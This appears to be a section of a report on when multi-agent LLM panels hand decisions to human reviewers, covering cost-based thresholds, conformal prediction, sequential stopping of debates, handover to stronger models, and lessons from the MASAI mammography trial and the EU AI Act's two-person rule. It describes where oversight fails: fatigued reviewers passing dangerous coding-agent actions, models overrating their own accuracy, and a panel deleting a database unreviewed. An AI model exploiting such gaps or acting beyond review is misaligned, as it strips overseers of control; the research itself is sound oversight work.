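In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent left one out. Only people who could edit the plan had a chance to prevent this. In the trip task, the plan was good, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary, and supervising its actions helped. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and editing it made results worse. The best time to step in therefore depended on where the error was, which participants did not know in advance.

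People were also poor at telling when a plan needed their help. Among participants who could not edit the three faulty plans, only 3% to 21%, depending on the task and condition, said they did not trust the plans. Being involved in both stages also took more mental effort. Requiring everyone to help at the planning stage would thus have taken up people's attention on all six tasks, done harm on some and fixed few of the faulty plans.

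Early involvement works better when the person has information that the agents lack. In *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents wrote research reports and could ask a user what the report should cover. The researchers tested two models on 30 tasks, letting the agents ask questions at only one stage or at every stage. They scored each report out of 100 on how closely it matched a target report.

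| Model | No questions | Planning only | Research only | Writing only | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.7 | 75.8 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.5 | 62.3 | 57.7 | 55.2 | 63.2 |

Asking the user a question during planning helped both models more than asking at any other single stage, although the agents could ask only once then and up to three times during research. For Llama, asking once during planning brought almost the whole benefit of asking throughout. The user was played by another AI model with access to the target report, so its answers were better informed than many people's would be. In a small check with two real users and ten tasks, human answers raised Gemini's score from 71.3 to 76.8, while simulated answers raised it to 78.4. The agents also divided up the work instead of voting, and the user told them what was wanted instead of judging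 whether they were right.

Mistaken early guidance can spread just as good guidance does. *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (2025) reports that a system with early human input performed best, but warns that wrong feedback at that stage could grow "as a snowball effect". It recommends a way to remove such feedback from the agents' memory. Someone reviewing a panel would also need a way to do this if they gave a wrong verdict before the blind round.

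The lack of a direct test is consistent with *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the field that finds researchers mostly study the choice, form and timing of an intervention separately. Researchers could test timing directly in panels by randomly assigning patches with known faults to human review after the blind round, during the discussion or after the joint verdict. Reviewers would need the same power to override at every point for the comparison to be fair. Half of the late reviewers could also see the blind answers.

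## How to set the threshold for calling a human

Since neither people nor models reliably recognise the right moment to step in, a team can set an escalation threshold in advance. The threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Suppose the panel is right about a case with probability p, an error costs L, a review costs c, and the reviewer gives the wrong verdict at a rate of h. Accepting the panel's verdict then costs (1 − p)L on average. Handing the decision to the reviewer costs c + hL. Review is cheaper when

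c + hL < (1 − p)L, or p < 1 − h − c/L.

If an error costs $1,000, a review costs $20 and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93. A case on which the panel is 85% likely to be right should go to the reviewer, because accepting the verdict costs $150 on average and reviewing it costs $70, including the average cost of the reviewer's errors.

Now suppose the reviewer sees that the panel is unanimous and defers to it too readily, so h rises to 0.20. The threshold falls to 0.78 because the review is worse, even though the panel is no more reliable. Reviewing the same case now costs $220 on average, compared with $150 for accepting the panel's verdict, so the team is better off accepting it. Lowering the threshold avoids paying for poor reviews but leaves the panel's errors in place. Restoring the reviewer's independence would cut the average cost of this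 case from $150 to $70.

A single error rate is a simplification, because a reviewer who follows the panel makes most mistakes where the panel is wrong. Let d be the share of the panel's errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right verdicts that the reviewer spoils. Review then pays when

(1 − p)dL > c + psL.

With d = 0.95 and s = 0.05, the threshold is 0.93, as before. With d = 0.30 and s = 0.01, it falls only to 0.90, but reviewing the 85% case now saves $16.50 instead of $80. A reviewer who always agrees with the panel saves nothing at any threshold. Teams can estimate d by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

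### When reviewers are scarce

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer is always free. If 100 cases a day fall below 0.93 and the staff can review only 40, the team should pick the 40 where review saves the most. When all errors cost the same, those are the cases with the lowest p, and the threshold drops until only 40 qualify. When costs differ, the expected saving from a review is (1 − p − h)L − c. A case with p = 90% and $10,000 at stake comes before one with p = 60% and $1,000 at stake, because reviewing the first saves $480, compared with $330 for the second. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) similarly recommends ranking cases by how much a person's answer is likely to improve the decision, since a model can be uncertain about cases where a person would not help.

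*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for cases that wait in a queue. It assumes that the experts are always right, which makes the threshold 1 − M/L, where M is the cost of a review plus the cost of the delay it causes for other cases. A longer queue raises M and so lowers the threshold. In the example above, a backlog that adds $80 to the cost of each review would lower the threshold from 0.93 to 0.85.

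Their system also has to learn how reliable the AI is, but it gets feedback only on the cases it sends to an expert. If the AI gets a few answers right by chance at one confidence level, the system may accept every later answer at that level and never correct its overestimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this with a cautious estimate of reliability that starts at zero and rises as experts confirm answers. A simpler precaution is to review a small random sample of accepted cases.

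Busy reviewers may also make more mistakes. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. The test used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most hard to classify. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Under the best policy, the reviewer saw 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. This result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which congestion makes fewer drafts worth checking and reduces the effort reviewers put into each one.

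### The thresholds that models already apply

An agent that decides for itself when to ask a person applies some threshold, even if nobody chose it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured this threshold in eight models. The models predicted real human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. Each case came with a hint about the accuracy of a simple rule, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

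The researchers fitted a line to each model's choices to find its threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. If the person is always right, the cost rule sets the threshold at 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. Each threshold therefore implies how many times worse an error is than a review.

| Model | Implied threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
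|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | – |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the prediction is certain to be right. The prompts in this test did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions would get an agent that asks for help far less often. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold, and all eight models are now old, so a team has to measure its own model and repeat the test after every upgrade.

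The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without a hint. These estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini was close on average, at 80% against an actual 78%, but in individual tests it underestimated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments. Such errors in effect shift the threshold, so an agent that has a threshold of 0.93 and overestimates its accuracy by ten points will escalate only when its real accuracy is below 0.83.

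The researchers then told the models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when it is less than 75% confident of being right. Without this information, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice in 62% of cases. Giving it the ratio or having it reason at length made almost no difference on its own, but doing both raised the figure to 79%. For GPT-5-mini, the figure rose from 65% to 76% with the ratio, to 73% with more reasoning, and to 87% with both.

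Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint and calculated the expected cost. The model then chose the option with the lower expected cost in at least 98% of cases on all four tasks, including the film ratings, which were not in its training. When the researchers removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when errors were four times as costly as reviews. The training had taught it to apply the cost rule, but it still needed a reliable value for p.

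### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a cut-off from past cases and does not require the agents' probabilities to be accurate. For a panel that gives a probability for every possible answer, it works like this:

1. The team runs the panel on past cases with known answers and averages the agents' probabilities.
2. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the panel gave to the true answer. A high score means that the panel thought the truth unlikely.
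3. The team chooses how often the output must contain the true answer, say 95% of the time. It sorts the n scores from low to high and takes the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off q.
4. For a new case, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one answer is left, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it sends the case to a person.

With 99 past cases, the cut-off is the 95th score. If that score is 0.80, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 20%. If the panel gives three answers 70%, 25% and 5%, the system keeps the first two and a person decides. If it gives them 90%, 8% and 2%, the system keeps only the first and acts on it.

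The method works because the score of a new case of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, including its own. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and if it is, the true answer passes the cut-off. This guarantee holds even when the probabilities are poor, but more answers then stay in the set, so more cases go to a person.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang and colleagues applied the method to a panel of three models that answered in a blind round and three discussion rounds. They used half the questions to set the cut-offs and the other half to test them. With a target of 95%, the set contained the true answer between 93.0% and 97.6% of the time, depending on the test and the round.

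The system acted as soon as a round left a single answer, and sent the case to a person if no round did. It escalated about 37% of cases across eight subjects with ten options per question. The table's last two columns show how the cut-off would treat unanimous answers after the final round.

| Subject | Cases sent to a person | Unanimous wrong answers flagged | Unanimous right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
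| Mathematics | 1.8% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 12.8% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 21.2% | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Economics | 26.1% | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Psychology | 45.9% | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Engineering | 47.4% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Health | 65.8% | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Law | 93.8% | 97.5% | 95.9% |

In law, the method caught almost every unanimous error because it sent almost everything to a person. In mathematics, it caught only four of 35 unanimous errors because the agents were nearly certain of their wrong answers. Across all subjects, the panel was right in about 96% of the unanimous cases that the method did not flag and about 70% of those it did. With a threshold of 0.93, the cost rule would also send the flagged group to a person and accept the other group.

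A simpler rule, flagging every case in which the top answer had an average probability below 95%, did about as well. It would have caught 79.4% of the unanimous errors, compared with 81.9% for the conformal method, and would have flagged fewer right answers (26.8% instead of 31.9%). The advantages of conformal prediction are its guarantee and the short list of remaining answers it gives the reviewer, though the list doesn't help when the verdict can only be "safe" or "unsafe".

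### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers how often the set contains the true answer, averaged over all cases, so accuracy can fall below 95% on the cases the system settles alone. Suppose the system settles 63 cases out of 100 and the set omits the true answer in five. If all five are among the settled cases, about 8% of the automatic decisions are wrong. The panel can also do much worse on one type of case without the average showing it.

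New cases must also resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. A team that calibrated its panel on small bug fixes has no guarantee for changes to its login system, and it needs a new cut-off if it replaces one of the agents. A change in what the agents read can also void the guarantee. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four small models on answers the models gave alone, with a target coverage of 90%. When the models first read messages from invented peers who all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%, although the questions were of the same kind. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by using real discussions to calculate a separate cut-off for each round.

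A stricter target can make the method useless. At a 99% target, Wang and colleagues' answer sets were larger after discussion than before it in all eight subjects. In psychology, the average set grew from 6.0 to 8.7 of the ten options. Discussion had made the agents more confident in their remaining wrong answers, so the system had to keep answers with very low estimated probabilities to include the correct one often enough.

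*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a guarantee for each step an agent takes does not extend to the whole run. If each of 20 independent steps has a 95% chance of including the right action, all 20 include the right action only 36% of the time. Discussion rounds raise a similar problem. The guarantee holds for a round chosen in advance, but Wang and colleagues' system acts as soon as a round leaves only one answer, so a wrong answer has several chances to be accepted.

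### When to stop a discussion

Sequential testing deals with evidence that arrives in stages. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each round, an AI judge rates how closely the agents agree, from 0 to 1. The system compares how common that score was in past discussions that had converged with how common it was in those that had not. It adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total and stops when the total reaches one of two limits:

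- At ln((1 − β)/α) or above, it concludes that the agents have converged.
- At ln(β/(1 − α)) or below, it concludes that they will not reach a consensus.

Here α is the accepted risk of declaring convergence wrongly, and β is the risk of missing it. If both are 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94, which correspond to odds of 19 to 1. In Morandi's example, converged discussions score 0.67 on average and the others 0.37. A score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the total, so the discussion stops after one round. A score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93, and the system declares no consensus. A score of 0.65 adds only about 1.50, so the agents need a second round, in which another 0.65 would bring the total just over the upper limit.

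The stated risks assume that each score is independent of the last, which is unlikely when the agents have read one another's work. In Morandi's simulations, strong correlation between rounds raised both error rates from below 2% to about 7%.

Morandi also ran the test with three strong models from different companies, setting the limits to detect convergence on right answers. On school mathematics, the test usually stopped after one round and used about four model calls per question, compared with 15 for a fixed five-round debate. Accuracy was 97% with the test and 99% with the fixed debate, a difference that was not statistically significant. But a plain vote on the blind answers also scored 99% with only three calls, so the test mainly avoided discussion that was not needed.

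On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, the test almost never ended the discussion early. The discussion ran to the limit of eight rounds on 99.5% of questions and used 32 calls per question. The judge's average score was 0.95 when the panel ended up wrong and 0.93 when it was right, so the score barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones. This problem was already visible in the 40 practice questions used to set up the test. A team can run the same check before relying on any measure of agreement.

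Morandi suggests sending discussions with no consensus to a person or a stronger model. This makes sense for lasting disagreement, but it misses panels that agree on a wrong answer after discussion. A discussion that reaches the round limit is a separate outcome because the test has not reached a conclusion. It also deserves a person's attention when the stakes are high.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as *From Debate to Decision*, proposes a rule that can stop the debate in any round. The user first sets the share of wrong actions they will tolerate. After each round, the system finds the most similar past debates and cautiously estimates how often the panel was right at that stage. If the user tolerates 15%, the system reserves three percentage points for errors in that estimate and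 two for information lost in summarising the debate. That leaves ten points, so the system acts once the estimate reaches 90%. If no round reaches 90%, it calls a person.

In tests, this system settled up to 84% of questions without a person and was right on up to 96% of those. Where it regularly settled questions itself, it used only 9% to 12% of its error budget. But the researchers had chosen budgets that kept this share at or below 10% in trial data, so the budget is a poor forecast of the actual error rate. The guarantee also depends on similar debates having similar accuracy, which the researchers can check only indirectly.

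### Which signals to use and when to record them

A threshold can be set on a model's stated confidence, which takes the least computation to obtain, but a cut-off that suits one model may not suit another. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), which compared models at labelling text, found that GPT-4o never stated a confidence above 0.9, so a cut-off at 0.9 would have sent all its work to a person. Gemini Flash stated a confidence of at least 0.7 for over 91% of its labels, and differences in confidence below 0.9 were a poor guide to quality. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement among repeated answers from one model separated right from wrong answers about twice as well as stated confidence, but took about ten times as much computation.

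Repeated answers from one model can all contain the same mistake. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) instead measures how improbable one model's answer is according to another model. In 14 of 15 comparisons on school mathematics, this measure was better than the first model's own uncertainty for deciding which questions to pass to a stronger model. Disagreement in the blind round uses the same idea and requires no extra work when a panel has already voted, but it misses errors that all the agents share.

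Irreversibility changes L in the cost rule, not p. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how a system could recover from them. By default, the system asks a person before taking any action in the three classes that are hardest to undo. An action belongs in an easier class only if the means of recovery, such as a backup, exists. People may still be harmed before the system recovers, as in the shop's login patch example.

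The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends escalating if confidence is low, if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds the agent's limit. The first formula in this section does not require review of every irreversible action. If the reviewer errs 5% of the time, the formula's threshold cannot exceed 0.95, so a panel that is 97% reliable could delete a customer database without review.

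The formula fails here because it assigns the same cost to wrongly blocking an action and wrongly allowing it. Suppose a wrong deletion costs $100,000 and blocking a correct one costs $200. If the reviewer stops 95% of wrong deletions and blocks 5% of correct ones, a review prevents 0.03 × 0.95 × $100,000 = $2,850 of expected damage and costs about $30. Review remains worthwhile until the panel is about 99.97% reliable. Roitman's rule is therefore sensible for most irreversible actions, even when the agents are confident.

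*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion for automating an action, but also compares the time available with the time a competent person needs. If there is too little time for a review, someone has to decide in advance whether to let the agents act alone or not automate the action at all. The message to the reviewer also matters. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask, separates requests for permission, such as whether to delete a file, from requests for a missing fact, such as which of two files the user means.

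| Signal | What it estimates | When to record it | Risk of recording it late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | p | With each blind answer, and again in the round where the threshold applies | Other agents' answers may have changed it |
| Blind-round disagreement | p | Before the agents exchange answers | Discussion may have removed it |
| Irreversibility | L | Before the agents start, and again just before the action | The action may already have done harm |

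### Asking a stronger model first

A doubtful case can go to a stronger model before it goes to a person. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LEASH* with agents that operate a computer. A small model began each task and handed it to Claude Opus 5 when it seemed likely to fail. The LEASH system estimated this by checking whether the small model's internal numbers were closer to those from its past failures or its past successes. It checked before the task and after each action.

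LEASH sets its thresholds to fit a limit on the share of tasks handed over. If a team can hand over 60% of tasks and hands over 40% at the start, the later check should hand over a third of the rest, since (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 1/3. The system ranks past tasks by their scores and places each cut-off where it would have handed over the desired share. The scores therefore need to put tasks in roughly the right order, but they don't need to be accurate probabilities. A team with a fixed number of human reviewers could set its threshold the same way.

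With Qwen3.5-35B as the small model, LEASH handed 64% of tasks over to Opus 5 and completed 73.7% of all tasks. The small model alone completed 37.4%, and Opus 5 alone 72.9%. LEASH cost $0.41 per task, 19% less than using Opus 5 throughout. Handing over the same share at random gave a success rate of only 61.7%.

The timing of the handover also mattered. On the tasks that LEASH handed over most often, it succeeded 64.6% of the time at $0.67 per task. When the researchers shuffled the handover times, success fell to 60.4% and the cost rose to $0.79. However, the score used to make these decisions was only weakly predictive. In the two models with reported figures, a failing step scored higher than a successful one about 58% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score also estimates only the small model's chance of failing, so it doesn't measure whether the stronger model will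 succeed.

No human took part in the LEASH experiment, but the cost rule shows how much a stronger model could save by handling escalated cases before a reviewer does. Suppose escalated cases cost $70 each when they all go to a person, and the stronger model costs $1 per case. If the model settles 70% of them with 98% accuracy and passes on the rest, the average cost is 1 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = $36. However, the cases it passes on are probably the hardest. If the reviewer errs on 15% of those instead of 5%, the average cost rises to $66. The person still handles 70% fewer cases, but the saving falls from $34 to $4 per case.

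## Escalation rules in breast screening and biometric identification

The Swedish MASAI trial tested an escalation threshold in routine breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, and one read the rest. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

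### One reader or two

The score ran from 1 to 10, and each whole number was meant to cover about a tenth of all mammograms. Mammograms that scored 1 to 9 got one reading, and those that scored 10 got two. When Transpara failed to give a score, as it did for 0.7% of mammograms, the image got the standard double reading, so software failures led to more checking.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the trial's interim report, gives the evidence behind the cut-off. In earlier studies of stored mammograms, 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored 10. So did 45% of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. In the interim results from about 40,000 women, the risk rises sharply at the top of the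 scale.

| Score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A rough calculation shows why a second reading is more useful for mammograms with the highest risk scores. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018) covers 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read separately. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers added 82, or one for about every 1,200 second readings. The second readers also called back another 612 women for further tests. If second readers added the same proportion of cancers at every risk level in the Swedish trial, they would find one extra cancer in about 120 readings of mammograms that scored 10, and one in about 7,700 readings of the others.

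The researchers decided in advance how much harm they would tolerate for the time saved, though they did not use the previous section's cost rule to set the cut-off. According to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the new procedure would succeed if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. At the rate later seen in the control group, that limit is about 19 extra interval cancers among 53,000 women, in return for about 48,000 fewer readings.

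The registration also predicted that about 10% of mammograms would get two readings, but only 7.2% had a score of 10, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). When the population changes, a fixed cut-off can therefore send more or fewer cases to a second person than planned.

### What the radiologists saw before judging

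Radiologists saw the risk score before they read the image. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to read the image before turning the marks on. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group.

The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on mammograms they knew were low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on those they knew were high-risk. The score gives the rate of cancer among similar images but does not suggest an answer, so its influence differs from the anchoring that Rosbach and colleagues studied in pathologists. A careful radiologist should need less evidence to recall a woman when the rate is one in 14 than when it is one in 5,100.

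The danger is that radiologists stop looking closely at images with low scores. False alarms did not increase, so Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful reliance on the AI. This suggests that radiologists did not trust high scores too much, but too much trust in low scores would cause missed cancers, so the interval cancers are a better test for it. Lång and colleagues add that reliance could grow once radiologists believe the procedure is safe.

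In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, researchers kept the AI's opinion from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI acted as an independent reader and that any mammogram scoring above a set threshold went to a joint discussion. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by about 4% in that trial, compared with 29% in MASAI, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). Hernström and colleagues suggest that showing radiologists the AI's results may explain part of the gap, but so may the different software. The review advises against pooling such trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

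### Results and their uncertainty

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, counting interval cancers as misses. The 6.7-point rise was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

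Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates this by crediting the AI with a 12% reduction. The upper end is just inside the 20% limit, so the trial gives good evidence that the new procedure is not much worse than double reading, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

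The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates above imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups of almost equal size, most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found within two years otherwise. Finding them sooner may still help, and Hernström and colleagues note that they were mostly small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm. The number of lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase with AI support, although the number of intermediate-grade ones rose by nine.

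AI support cut reading workload by 44.3% in the interim report and by 44.2% over the whole trial. Both figures are based on the number of readings, including those at joint meetings, rather than the time spent on them. Lång and colleagues estimated that the first 40,000 AI-supported screenings saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work, but they assumed a rate of 50 readings an hour and did not measure reading times.

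The trial compared whole procedures, so its results cannot separate the effect of the cut-off from the effects of the visible scores and the marks. The marks may have helped radiologists find enough extra cancers to outnumber any missed through single reading. A hospital that copied only the cut-off could therefore get worse results. The readings were also all done at one centre, mostly by experienced radiologists, with one AI system and one make of X-ray machine.

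### When two readers disagree

Double reading needs a rule for when readers disagree. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists looked again and decided together. Radiologists referred 3.8% of mammograms in the AI-supported group and 3.7% in the control group. The second reader could see the first reader's opinion, as is usual in that region, so even the cases with the highest scores did not get two independent judgements.

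Practice varies elsewhere. European guidelines suggest double reading with a way to settle disagreements, but *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* notes that they do not specify whether the two readings should be independent. In Britain, the reporting software lets second readers view the first reader's opinion, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

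*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's opinion with those who could not, across 1.1 million screenings at 43 English centres. Disagreements went to arbitration, in which a third reader or a group decided. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader wanted to recall her, the second agreed 74.7% of the time when the first opinion was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second wanted a recall in 2.3% of cases either way. Second readers thus seem to have been influenced by the first opinion only when it favoured recall.

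A second reader who copies the first reader's vote for recall can cause an unnecessary recall, because two such votes usually bypass arbitration, where a third person might have cleared the woman. When the first opinion was hidden, 3.96% of women were ultimately recalled, compared with 4.16% when it was visible. A slightly larger share of the recalled women had cancer (22.1% compared with 20.6%), and sensitivity was practically the same.

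Hiding the first reader's opinion may not explain all of these differences. Centres chose their own practice, and even first readers, who had no earlier opinion to copy, recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind. But recall rates differed similarly within the six centres that used both practices.

Hiding the first opinion had a different effect in a Dutch programme that Cooper and colleagues discuss, which recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. The radiologists there alternated each month between hiding and showing the first opinion. Hiding it raised sensitivity from 76% to 83% and false alarms from 2.2% to 2.6% of screenings. Independent readers disagree more often, so recalling every woman they disagree on finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. With arbitration, an arbitrator can dismiss the weaker alarms.

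### Two people by law

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires human checks on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, whatever the system's confidence. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

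Recital 17 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines remote biometric identification systems as those that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The European Commission gives examples that fall outside this definition, including unlocking a phone with one's face and a stadium entrance camera that people must step in front of to get in.

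Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person check only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. But these fields include some of the most serious uses of an identification, such as arresting someone.

The rule does not apply until 2 December 2027, the date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Systems already on the market or in use by then come under the rule only if their design later changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

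The Act does not specify how independent the two people have to be. Another explanatory note, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, allows one of them to be the system's operator and accepts an automatic log of the separate checks as sufficient. Neither the article nor the note states whether the second person may see the first one's answer.

Whether the second person sees the first person's answer could matter a great deal. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each person, working independently, wrongly confirms 10% of them. One check leaves ten false matches, and two leave one. If the second person instead sees the first answer and goes along with half of the wrong confirmations, five remain. Both people also see the system's match before they judge, so they may share its mistake even if they never see each other's answers. The Act addresses this only by requiring that overseers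 be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much.

### Attention by risk or every time

Under the Swedish procedure, at least one person reads every mammogram, and a second person reads those where another reading is most likely to help. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm every identification before an organisation acts on it, so one person's doubt is enough to block action, as under the unanimity rule that Ullah and Serwadda studied. Nobody has to check the faces that the system failed to match, so the requirement protects against wrong identifications but not missed ones.

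A risk-based rule needs outcome data to set the cut-off and to check it afterwards. The Swedish researchers had earlier studies, a cancer registry that would show which cancers screening had missed, and two years to wait for the results. They also planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have halted the trial if radiologists with AI support were finding only three cancers per 1,000 women rather than the usual five. A software team would need to know which merged patches later caused faults, including those that nobody had escalated.

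An organisation can adopt a two-person rule without any such data, which makes it suitable for a new system or where harm would be irreversible. The rule does need enough staff, because twice as many matches means twice as much work, and hurried people may start to confirm whatever they see. A log of two confirmations won't show that this has happened, just as the approvals under Manji's name did not show who had made the decision. The organisation would still need to test the checkers, for example with planted false matches.

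Neither case involves a panel of language-model agents or compares an early review with a late one. The saving in the Swedish trial depended on a score that separated risky cases from safe ones well. In the interim data, radiologists found cancer about 360 times as often at a score of 10 as at scores of 1 to 7. Split votes in Shu's blind round were wrong only slightly more often than unanimous ones, far too small a difference to justify sending only the split votes to a person. Transpara scored each image before anyone else gave an opinion. The closest equivalent in a panel is the blind vote, so a team copying the Swedish rule would first have to measure how well that vote predicts errors.

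The benefit of showing radiologists the score first may not carry over to people reviewing AI agents' work either. Radiologists read thousands of mammograms a year, and the score had a known relation to cancer. The relation between a message such as "all three agents approve this patch" and actual faults is unknown until someone measures it, and Tsuchiya and Baba's participants followed unanimous AIs about as readily when the AIs were wrong as when they were right.

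The findings on second readers depend less on the kind of AI, because they concern how one person's opinion affects another's. If two people review a panel's verdict on a patch, the second should answer before seeing the first person's decision, and the team should agree in advance on what happens if they disagree. If the patch changes a login system, the team could block the merge until a third person has reviewed it.
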